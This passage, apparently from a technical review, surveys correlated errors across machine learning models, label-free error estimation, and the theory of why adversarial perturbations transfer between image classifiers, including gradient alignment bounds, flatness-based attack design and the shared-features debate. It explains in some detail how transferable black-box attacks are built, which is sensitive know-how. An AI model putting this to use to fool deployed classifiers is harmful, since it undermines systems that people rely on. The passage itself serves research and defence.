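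Most direct measurements of κ between families use altered images, on which models make enough errors to compare. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) reports the following values of κ between a ResNet-50 and three other models trained on ImageNet. BagNet-9 is a convolutional network that can use only very small patches of the image. Cue-conflict images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

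| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Stylised images | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S (vision transformer) | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 (convolutional) | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

The transformer's errors overlap with the ResNet's less than VGG-16's do, but more than BagNet-9's do, even though BagNet-9 is also convolutional. Architecture family is therefore an unreliable guide to how similar two models are. BagNet-9's κ values may be low partly because the ceiling on κ depends on accuracy, and the table does not match the models for accuracy.

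Small differences in such tables may be noise. The highest κ Geirhos and colleagues found, 0.793 for a DenseNet and a ResNet, came from only 160 line drawings. Klein and colleagues calculated that even with 400 images, a 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide. They reanalysed published comparisons and found that many reported differences between vision models were not statistically significant, though the general difference between people and models remained.

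#### Whether people find the same images hard

If networks failed mainly on images that are ambiguous to everyone, their errors would overlap with people's. In experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. On cue-conflict images, κ averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and a ResNet-50. The overlap was also close to chance for line drawings, but higher for silhouettes. Newer models come closer, and *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and recent vision models.

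These results suggest that much of what is difficult for networks is not difficult for people, at least on altered images. They are only indirect evidence about the images on which networks disagree. κ also counts a person and a network as agreeing when both are right, so it does not isolate ambiguous images. Isolating those would require showing people the images on which networks disagree and recording how often people disagree too.

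### Estimating error without labels

Labelling data is often expensive, so it would be useful to estimate models' error from how often they disagree. Two networks that each have error rate e can disagree on between 0 and 2e of the images. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the actual rate was close to e for pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with many different settings. The test error was typically 0.9 to 1.0 times the disagreement rate when the two networks learned from separate halves of the data, and 1.0 to 1.3 times when they learned from the same data with different seeds.

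The results of Bhojanapalli and colleagues allow a separate check of how well the disagreement rate estimates error. The two differ by at most 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. On ImageNet and iNaturalist, disagreement is only about two thirds of the error, so it would have given an ImageNet error estimate of 15% instead of the actual 24%.

Jiang and colleagues proved that two training runs of a network disagree, on average, as often as a single run is wrong, provided that the votes of many runs are calibrated. Votes are calibrated if a class that gets a share q of them is correct in a share q of such cases. For example, on images where 80% of runs vote "cat" and 20% vote "dog", two random runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If 80% of these images show cats and 20% show dogs, a random run is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. But if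 only 60% show cats and the rest show dogs, the probability of an error rises to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, while the disagreement stays at 0.32. The ImageNet runs were overconfident in this sense, because they agreed with each other more often than with the correct label.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this condition is so strong that the result follows from it almost immediately. It is also circular in practice, because checking whether the votes are calibrated on new data requires labels, and with labels one can measure the error directly. Without them, one has to assume that calibration carries over from earlier data. Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration worsened on images where the networks disagreed more, and worsened further on a collection with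 a different mix of images. The objection is stronger against the theory than against the observation, because error in the same experiments still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the calibration measures do not explain.

Results are mixed on shifted data, which differ systematically from the training set. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on pictures in one of four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error except in three combinations, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches. A user without labels could not have identified these exceptions.

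*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates a network's accuracy on shifted data without assuming that disagreement equals error. For many datasets, plotting models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on ordinary data gives points close to a line. The paper reports that in these cases, plotting the agreement between pairs of networks in the same way also gives a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so one can fit the agreement line and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on shifted data from its known accuracy on ordinary data. If the fitted line takes 90% to 75%, for instance, a network that is 90% accurate on ordinary data should be about 75% accurate on the shifted data.

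Users can partly check the method by seeing whether the agreement points lie on a line. The method outperformed earlier ways of estimating accuracy on shifted data, but the paper does not claim that the pattern is universal. It describes the match between the two lines as specific to neural networks and leaves the reason for it to future work.

### Searching for inputs that split models

Accurate models rarely disagree on a test set, so a random sample contains few informative cases. Testers can search for these cases with differential testing, a software engineering technique. They give the same input to several programs that should behave identically and treat any difference in output as a sign of a bug. DeepXplore, a tool from 2017, applied this to neural networks. It starts with an input on which several networks agree and uses their gradients to change it until one network disagrees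 with the others. It also tries to activate parts of the networks that earlier tests left inactive. If the change has not altered the correct answer, the disagreement shows that at least one network is wrong, but not which one.

*Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes using human judgements to compare models on images made so that two models classify them differently. An algorithm can start from random noise and adjust it until one model classifies it as, say, a 3 and the other as a 7. People then classify the image, and any answer they give contradicts at least one of the models. Repeating this with many images and pairs of models shows which models' decision boundaries are closer to those of people.

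Synthesising controversial images generalises the adversarial attack. An ordinary attack assumes that the perturbed image still belongs to its original class, so the perturbation must be small. The search for a controversial image does not require knowing the correct label in advance, so it can move far from any real photograph. It can therefore reveal differences between models that behave alike on natural images. However, a model that matches people better on synthetic images does not necessarily match them better on photographs.

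### Errors that all the models share

Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that every model makes. Lockfisch and colleagues found medical images that all 50 copies of a network misclassified. Judged by agreement alone, these predictions look as reliable as unanimous correct ones. Shared mistakes also violate the calibration condition, under which a unanimous vote is always right, so they push the error rate above the disagreement rate.

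Language models share many of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models in one collection both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among the 349 models in the other collection, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company or with the same base architecture. They also overlapped more between more accurate models, even after accounting for company and architecture. Image classifiers share errors too. Figures from Bhojanapalli and colleagues imply that when classifiers from two ImageNet runs are both wrong, they choose the same one of 999 wrong classes about 68% of the time.

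Some of these shared errors may come from wrong labels. When a label is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be scored as making the same mistake. This would also make agreement on errors rise with accuracy. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* cites an estimate that about 6% of ImageNet labels are plainly wrong. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain all of the overlap, but people would need to recheck the labels to separate these cases from real shared mistakes.

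Shared errors undermine the common practice of using one language model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company.

Voting among models also suffers when they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote often missed a correct answer that was among the responses.

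## When a perturbation made for one model changes another model's output

A perturbation that moves an image across the source model's decision boundary changes the target model's label only if it also moves the image across the target's boundary.

### The first-order condition

Let m be the target model's margin on an image, and let g be the gradient of that margin with respect to the pixels. A small perturbation δ changes the margin to about m + g · δ. The attacker can't see g, so they take a step of length ε in the direction that lowers the source model's margin fastest. If the two models' gradients form an angle θ, then

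target's new margin ≈ m − ε ‖g‖ cos θ.

The target gives a wrong label once this is negative, that is, when ε ‖g‖ cos θ > m. Dividing by ‖g‖ gives

ε cos θ > d, where d = m / ‖g‖.

If the target's boundary is flat, d is the image's distance from it and ε cos θ is how far the step moves the image towards it.

Suppose the target's boundary is 1.2 away from the image and the step has length ε = 2. The step crosses the boundary only if the cosine between it and the direction to the boundary exceeds 1.2/2 = 0.6. A cosine of 0.7 moves the image 1.4 towards the boundary, which is enough to cross it, but a cosine of 0.5 moves the image only 1.0, so the target still classifies it correctly.

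A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is typically about 1/√3072 ≈ 0.02. A random step would need a length of about 67 to move the image 1.2 towards the boundary. That is longer than the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one, which is 55 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. This is why random noise of modest size rarely changes a label. For the same reason, a cosine of 0.2 between two networks' gradients is far too high to be an accident, even though it is too low for an attack to succeed in this example.

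The condition also implies that a perturbation that only just reaches the source's boundary can fail to reach the target's, even when the target's boundary is no further away. With a cosine of 0.9, the perturbation must be about 12% longer to reach it.

With an l∞ budget, the attacker shifts every pixel by ε according to the sign of the source's gradient, so transfer depends on whether the source's and target's gradient signs match rather than on the angle between the gradients. Suppose the signs match on pixels that carry 60% of the target's total gradient, counted in absolute values. The shifts on the remaining pixels work against the attack and cancel 40 of those 60 percentage points, so the target's margin falls by only 20% as much as in a white-box step.

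### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the same relation for the loss, which rises as the margin falls. They used it to define three quantities:

- **Gradient size** is the norm of the target's loss gradient. Multiplied by ε, it gives the largest rise in loss that an l2 step can cause, to first order.
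- **Gradient alignment** is the cosine between the source's and the target's gradients. It gives the share of that largest rise that a transfer attack achieves.
- **Variability** is the variance of the source's loss at the original image across copies of the source trained on different samples of the same kind of data. If it is high, the loss surface differs a lot between copies, and an attack is more likely to end at a peak that exists in only one of them.

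The team tested these quantities on handwritten 8s and 9s, with source and target models trained on separate sets of 5,900 images. The models included support vector machines, logistic regressions and small neural networks, each trained with strong and with weak regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions. Strongly regularised targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool with white-box attacks. Strongly regularised sources had losses that varied less, and their adversarial examples transferred better on average, even when the sources were trained on only a fifth of their data. Transfer attacks also came closer to the success of white-box attacks when the source and target were better aligned.

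Gradient size is comparable only between models of the same type. The weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model. The first-order condition suggests that this is because vulnerability depends on the margin divided by the gradient's norm, which is the distance d. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten multiplies both its gradient and its margin by ten, so d and the model's labels stay the same.

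The approach fails for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Their scores change in jumps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere and the condition implies that small perturbations have no effect. Yet examples computed on other models easily caused random forests to misclassify. Demontis and colleagues found one tree that classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

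### Why transfer differs in the two directions

Transfer can work in one direction only. The cosine between two models' gradients is the same whichever model is the source, but their boundaries can be at different distances from the image. Suppose model A's boundary is 1.2 from an image and model B's is 1.6, with a cosine of 0.7 and a perturbation budget of 2. A step computed on either model moves the image 1.4 towards the other's boundary, so the example made on B changes A's label, but the example made on A does not change B's.

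*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports large differences of this kind between ImageNet networks. The tests used 100 images that all the networks labelled correctly. With an iterated attack, examples made on GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152 61% of the time, while examples made on ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet 89% of the time. With a single gradient step, the rates were 75% and 88%.

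For the single step, the alignment at the original image is the same in both directions, so the difference must come from the targets' boundary distances or from curvature. The iterated attack also depends on the source's loss surface, because each new gradient sets the next step. The wider gap could mean that GoogLeNet's loss is more variable and that repeated steps overfit to it, but the experiment did not measure this.

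### Bounds on the transfer rate

The first-order condition is an approximation for a single image. Yang and colleagues (2021) proved upper and lower bounds on the probability of transfer over a distribution of images in *TRS*. They count a targeted attack as transferring when both models label the original image correctly and give the perturbed image the attacker's chosen label.

Both bounds assume an l2 budget of ε and β-smooth models, which means that the gradient of each model's loss changes by at most β per unit of distance. The lower bound also assumes that the attack succeeds on the source with probability at least 1 − α. Let e₁ and e₂ be the source's and target's error rates on ordinary images, and let s_min be the lowest cosine between their gradients at any input and for any label. Then

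P(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (e₁ + e₂) − [ε(1 + α) + c₁(1 − α)] / (c₂ + ε) − [ε(1 − α) / (c₂ + ε)] · √(2 − 2s_min).

The constants c₁ and c₂ are defined separately for the source and target models. Each is a maximum or minimum, over all inputs, of the change in the model's loss divided by the norm of the loss gradient, with a correction of βε²/2 for curvature.

The square root is the distance between two gradients after rescaling both to length one, so better alignment raises the guarantee. However, the guarantee is weak. Yang and colleagues argue that c₂ is small, which makes the last term about (1 − α)√(2 − 2s_min). The guarantee can then be above zero only if s_min exceeds 0.5, so a single input with poorly aligned gradients is enough to make it uninformative.

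The upper bound assumes in addition that no gradient has a norm above B. Let L₁ and L₂ be the models' average losses on ordinary data, s_max the highest cosine at any input, and ℓ_min the lowest loss that either model gives the attacker's chosen label on an unperturbed input. Then

P(transfer) ≤ (L₁ + L₂) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + s_max)/2)) − βε²],

provided ε is small enough for the denominator to be positive.

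With the made-up values ℓ_min = 5, B = 1, ε = 1, β = 0.5 and L₁ + L₂ = 0.2, the bound is 8% if the two gradients always coincide and falls only to 7.2% if they are always orthogonal. Keeping them orthogonal but raising β to 2.5 increases the bound to 25%. Orthogonality helps so little because the bound also covers an attacker who knows both models and can move halfway between the two gradients, a direction that has a cosine of 0.71 with each. The 8% bound also applies when source and target are the same network, so in this example even a white-box attack would rarely succeed.

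#### Why orthogonal gradients are not enough

When models are not smooth, transfer can be high even if gradient similarity is low. For example, two decision boundaries can zigzag tightly around the same straight line, with one running diagonally up wherever the other runs diagonally down. Their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere, but both boundaries lie within the same narrow strip, so any perturbation that crosses the strip changes both models' outputs. Smoothness rules this out because it limits how quickly the gradient can turn, which prevents tight zigzags.

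Yang and colleagues tested this by training ensembles with a penalty for similar gradients. With this penalty alone, a white-box PGD attack with an l∞ budget of 0.01 reduced the ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero. Adding a penalty for large gradients near each image kept accuracy at 50.5%. This is indirect evidence about transfer, since the second penalty also makes each network individually harder to attack.

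#### Smoothness of the source and of the target

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, studied how smoothness and alignment trade off in the source model. Adversarial training with a small budget made the source's loss much smoother and only slightly reduced its alignment with normally trained targets, so its examples transferred better. With larger budgets, the loss hardly became any smoother, alignment kept falling, and transfer declined. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, an l∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 on a normal ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 28.7% of the time. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the source, the rate was 52.1%. The decline at larger budgets qualifies the advice of Demontis and colleagues to choose strongly regularised sources, since too much smoothing can hurt transfer through lost alignment more than it helps.

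Alignment matters in the same way for perturbations meant to help. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, alter images before publication so that unknown models are more likely to label them correctly even after an attack. They compute these changes on an adversarially trained source model, but the method does not work for targets that are not robust themselves. This fits the finding that adversarial training moves a model's gradients away from those of normally trained networks.

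The effect of the target's smoothness is disputed. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) extended the upper bound to give each model its own smoothness and gradient limit, and concluded that less smooth targets resist transfer better. Taken alone, the formula implies the opposite, because more curvature in the target shrinks the denominator and raises the bound. Their conclusion holds only if the loss of smoothness lowers gradient similarity enough to outweigh this effect.

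Their experiments support the conclusion better than the formula does. Lowering the learning rate, which makes a network less smooth, improved robustness against transfer attacks by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness against attacks that repeatedly query the target by up to 28%. A defender who tunes a model against one kind of attack may therefore make the other kind easier.

### Flat regions and the discrepancy between models

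Newer bounds depend on the source model's loss around the finished adversarial example instead of its gradient at the original image. If the loss stays high throughout a neighbourhood, a target model with a slightly shifted loss surface will probably have a high loss there too. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) points out that flatness helps only when the loss is also high. The loss can also be flat around a correctly labelled photograph, where it is low.

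Researchers measure flatness in two ways. Zeroth-order flatness is the largest amount by which the attack gets worse within a given radius of the example. First-order flatness is the radius times the largest gradient norm in that neighbourhood. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks which optimise only one of these can stop at places that look flat but have sharp changes nearby. They combine both measures and report that their attack transfers better than six earlier ones.

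In principle, the first-order measure should be enough for an l2 neighbourhood. A loss cannot change by more than its largest gradient norm times the distance moved, so a small first-order value guarantees a small zeroth-order value. But practical attacks estimate both measures from a limited number of sampled points, so they can miss a nearby spike.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, combine flatness with a measure of how much source and target models differ. They treat the available source models as a sample from one population and the unknown target as a draw from another. An adversarial example's risk is its average failure to fool models from a population. Leaving out scaling factors, the bound is

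target risk ≤ risk on the sampled sources + sharpness + discrepancy + constant + sampling term.

Sharpness is how much the risk on the sampled source models can rise within a small distance of the example. In the simplest version of the bound, the discrepancy is the largest gap between the two populations' average losses on any example that works well against the source models. Two populations can differ greatly in architecture and still have a low discrepancy, as long as the same adversarial examples fool both. The discrepancy is therefore more relevant to transfer than overall similarity is, but the bound is somewhat circular, because a low discrepancy already means that successful examples transfer.

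The bound also gives little numerical assurance with a realistic number of source models. With ten source models, images of 3,072 values, and a neighbourhood radius equal to the perturbation budget, the sampling term exceeds 7, while the loss ranges only from 0 to 1. A larger radius reduces this term but increases the sharpness. The bound is more useful for designing attacks, since it suggests looking for flat regions shared by several dissimilar source models.

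### Long steps and unknown targets

The first-order estimate becomes less reliable as the step grows. For a β-smooth loss, a step of length ε can produce an error as large as βε²/2, so doubling the step doubles the predicted effect but quadruples the possible error. For an iterated attack, the cosine between the two models' gradients at the original image describes only the first step.

Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks were close to orthogonal, and very small perturbations transferred poorly. But when the typical change per pixel was about 23 out of 255 brightness levels, examples from the iterated attack fooled other networks 61% to 95% of the time. The size of the perturbations may partly explain this. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, such a change has an l2 length of about 35 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even if the cosine between this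 change and the direction to the target network's boundary were only 0.05, the image would move 1.75 towards that boundary. They also found that the networks' boundaries were well aligned, which local gradients do not show.

The budget, or limit on perturbation size, can reverse which models appear more alike. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compared models of fruit fly vision, whose connections follow a map of the fly's neurons, with convolutional networks trained on the same motion task. The fly models' gradients were more similar to each other than the convolutional networks' were, with an average cosine of 0.14. When each perturbation was just large enough to change the source model's output, 15% transferred between fly models and 29% between convolutional networks of the same size. With a fixed budget, the rates were 61% and 50%. With minimal budgets, transfer depends heavily on whether the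 input is closer to the target's boundary or the source's, so the family with better-aligned gradients need not have the higher transfer rate.

An attacker's greatest difficulty is that the target's margin, gradient and curvature are unknown. Demontis and colleagues note that alignment cannot be measured directly on a black-box target, and Zheng and colleagues call the target-dependent terms of their bound intractable. The attacker can measure the smoothness and variability of their own source models and how well these models align with each other. Predicting transfer from those measurements requires assuming that the target resembles the sources.

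## Shared features and the choice of wrong label

Gradient alignment measures whether two models respond alike to a small change in an image, but it does not explain why networks that began with different random weights would do so. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the similarity to the training data, arguing that images contain faint patterns that people overlook but that predict the correct label well. Training favours any pattern that raises accuracy, including these, and an attacker can reverse them with a small perturbation. Two networks that have learned the same faint patterns are therefore open to the same attack.

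### Useful features that a small change can reverse

The definitions assume two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. It is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, so f tends to be higher for class +1 than for class −1. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker changes every image to make y · f(x) as low as the budget allows. A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images, but under attack the average becomes negative, so the feature tends to indicate the wrong class.

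Waseda and colleagues analyse a simple model that shows how such a feature can arise. Suppose each of 1,000 pixels is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted up or down by 0.095 depending on the class. A guess based on one pixel is right only 54% of the time. Averaging all the pixels reduces the standard deviation to 1/√1000 ≈ 0.032, about a third of the shift, so a guess based on the average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker can reverse the shift by moving every pixel 0.19 toward the other class, which is about a fifth of a single pixel's standard deviation. The guess based on the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

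Whether a change is small depends on the measure. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for two Gaussian classes, vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the norm that limits the attacker and the natural variation of the data. A change can be tiny in pixel values but large compared with how much real images vary in that direction. In their model, for a fixed total variance, an attacker can do the least damage when the data vary equally in all directions.

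The definition also covers some features that the theory is not about. Gabriel Goh pointed out that adding a sensitive but meaningless pattern to a robust feature produces a feature that is useful but non-robust. An attacker could exploit the meaningless part, but the resulting perturbation would carry no information about any class. The theory therefore needs evidence that real perturbations carry such information.

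### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues obtained this evidence by training networks on nothing but adversarial examples:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50.
2. Give each training image a new label, either at random or by moving to the next class on the list, so that every cat becomes a "deer".
3. Perturb the image until the ResNet-50 gives it the new label. For CIFAR-10, the l2 budget was 0.5.
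4. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed images with their new labels.
5. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In the next-class version, every training image looks mislabelled to a person. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "bird".

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
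|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% and 11%. The new network was never trained on an ordinary picture of a cat labelled "cat", but it was trained on many other pictures that had been perturbed so that the ResNet-50 classified them as cats. Learning from the perturbations helped it recognise real cats, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that real cats share.

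The random version has another possible explanation, because a perturbation might also add faint traces of features that people use. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, which relies mainly on robust features, the new network still reached 25.2% accuracy. Goh also measured a small leak of this kind. The next-class version is harder to explain this way, because a network that learned from visible content would consistently give the wrong answer, calling test cats "deer". The new network assigned the next class to 16.2% of the test images and the correct class to 43.7%. With perturbations from the adversarially trained network, these figures were 65.5% and 5.8%.

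Another possible worry is that the researchers tuned the training settings to the test set, since they could not use held-out perturbed images to estimate how well a network would do on normal ones. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, the networks scored 55% with random labels and 44% with next-class labels.

In a complementary experiment, the team tried to remove the non-robust features. They altered randomly chosen images until each produced the same response in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network as a given training image did. They then trained a network on these altered images in the ordinary way. Under attack with an l2 budget of 0.25, this network was 48.2% accurate, compared with 4.5% for ordinary training on the original images and 82.5% for adversarial training. Changing only the data therefore gave the network much of the robustness of adversarial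 training, at least against this attack.

### Whether shared features cause transfer

If networks share weaknesses because they share features, an architecture that learns well from a ResNet-50's perturbations should also be easy to fool with them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images. The better an architecture then did on normal test images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. The relationship also held for targeted attacks, which counted as successful only if the second network gave the attacker's chosen label. Five architectures is a small sample, and some other similarity to the ResNet-50 could explain the correlation.

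Perturbations made without a source model provide further support. Tramèr and colleagues attacked classifiers that separate 3s from 7s by moving each digit a distance of 4 towards the other class, along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
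| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The perturbation depends only on the data, yet it harms all four models. Every linear or quadratic model that did not rely on this direction had low accuracy on the task. The result is less relevant to features that people can't see, because the shift leaves a faint but visible trace of the other digit in some images. The convolutional network was also much less affected than the others.

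#### Two accurate models with separate weaknesses

The same team showed that two accurate but vulnerable models need not share adversarial examples. On the ordinary task of telling 3s from 7s, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic model. The researchers then altered two pixels in the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s.

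Neither pixel predicts the class by itself, so a linear model, which adds up weighted pixel values, can't use this clue. A quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product gives the class perfectly. After both models were trained on the altered images, the usual gradient attack fooled the linear model, and reversing the sign of the product fooled the quadratic one. Neither change transferred to the other model, so an attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both.

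The example shows that two models can both be accurate and vulnerable without adversarial examples transferring between them. Giving the models different features to use removed the transfer, which fits the claim that transfer depends on shared features. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural dataset has this effect.

#### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Preetum Nakkiran raised a different objection in 2019 by constructing adversarial examples that fooled the source model but not a second network with the same architecture and training data. According to Waseda and colleagues, he concluded that some adversarial examples exploit directions unrelated to the true data, which would make them accidental "bugs" of one network.

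Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and that non-robust features need not be the only cause of vulnerability. They also count the result in their favour, because Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer and, as their theory predicts, could not be used to train a good classifier. Neither experiment measures how much of an ordinary perturbation consists of shared features and how much exploits quirks of the source network, and this is still disputed.

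### Features that are useful for only one learning objective

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that Ilyas and colleagues tested usefulness only in supervised learning, where a network learns to predict labels. They reason that a truly useful feature should also help networks trained in other ways, so they added three objectives that use no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to respond similarly to two altered copies of an image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise.

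The team made one set of images that contained mainly robust features and another whose labels depended only on non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set with every objective, then fitted a linear classifier to the learned features. Relative usefulness is this classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy from the original images. The values for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, included the following.

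| Training objective | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest value across the four objectives was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

However, the comparison is uneven because only the non-robust images were limited to small changes. Each began as an unrelated picture, which the team changed by at most 0.5 in l2 norm, so its visible content had nothing to do with its label. An objective that ignores labels is unlikely to favour a faint pattern over the visible picture. A second test partly avoids this problem by starting from random noise. Non-robust features taken from a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under contrastive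 learning but only 18.7% under supervised learning. Features from a masked-image network were weak everywhere, with 22.2% under their own objective and 21.7% under contrastive learning.

Attacks showed a similar pattern. With an l∞ budget of 4/255, adversarial examples transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception v3 that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks with different training objectives, even when the architecture was the same. Part of this gap depends on how one computes the attack. In one test, a classifier built on a contrastive network was 78.5% accurate. An attack on the contrastive loss reduced its accuracy only to 70.3%, but a simplified version, which pushed the image's internal features away from their original values, reduced it to 33.2%. An attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.8%.

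Li and colleagues also dispute the finding that ordinary training on filtered images produces a robust network. Against a stronger set of attacks with an l∞ budget of 4/255, a network trained this way kept only 12.4% accuracy, which suggests that filtering the data cannot replace adversarial training. This result does not undermine the relabelling experiment, and attacks would still transfer between supervised classifiers if they all learned the same shortcut. The objection mainly narrows the claim, since what two networks share depends on what they learned to do as well as on the data. This agrees with the finding by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues that the training objective affects errors on ordinary images more than architecture does.

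### Features that share internal dimensions

Superposition, in which features share internal dimensions, is a different possible explanation for why a feature is easy to exploit. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can use this overlap.

Suppose a network stores evidence for "cat", "dog" and "ship" in only two internal numbers. Each unit of cat evidence raises the first number by 1, and each unit of dog evidence raises the second by 1. Each unit of ship evidence lowers the first by 0.6 and raises the second by 0.8. A photograph with 1 unit of cat evidence and 0.6 units of dog evidence produces the pair (1, 0.6), which the network labels "cat". If an attacker adds 0.3 units of ship evidence, the pair becomes (0.82, 0.84) and the label changes to "dog", although the image still contains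 more evidence for "cat" than for anything else.

This attack transfers only to networks with a similar arrangement. In a network where ship evidence raises the first number by 0.6 and lowers the second by 0.8, the same change gives (1.18, 0.36), and the label stays "cat".

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that had to identify which of seven classes had the most evidence, using only two internal dimensions. When evidence for the classes appeared independently, networks with different seeds arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes appeared in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes tended to appear together in a fixed circular order, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% transferred. With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

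The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had two dimensions, the arrangement of the classes predicted how a perturbation would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. When it had ten, one for each class, the correlation was only 0.16. The arrangements were similar across seeds, as the account requires. However, the transfer rates of 5% to 98% come from the artificial task and compare networks of one design. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

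*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* makes a stronger case that superposition may be a main cause of adversarial vulnerability. The study used sparse autoencoders, which try to separate overlapping features, to examine a ResNet-18. Adversarial images from an iterated attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the network's last stage as unaltered images did, but a one-step attack barely changed the number. The study could not directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so it could not measure how much of the network's vulnerability superposition causes.

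The two theories differ on what makes a feature brittle. Ilyas and colleagues attribute brittleness to the data and the attacker's norm, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in a network that represented it in a direction of its own. The relabelling experiment does not decide between them, because under both theories a network can learn something real from perturbations. In the example with three classes, a new network could learn nothing about real dogs from ship evidence labelled "dog", but the most efficient perturbation would also add some dog evidence, which the network could learn from. Both theories also predict that networks trained on the same data will share weaknesses.

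### How often two models make the same mistake

Shared features easily explain why two models make the same mistake. If a perturbed image of a cat contains patterns typical of dogs, any network that uses those patterns may classify it as a dog. Waseda and colleagues studied why a second model sometimes classifies it as a frog instead. They measured how often the second model classified such images correctly, made the same mistake as the first, or made a different one.

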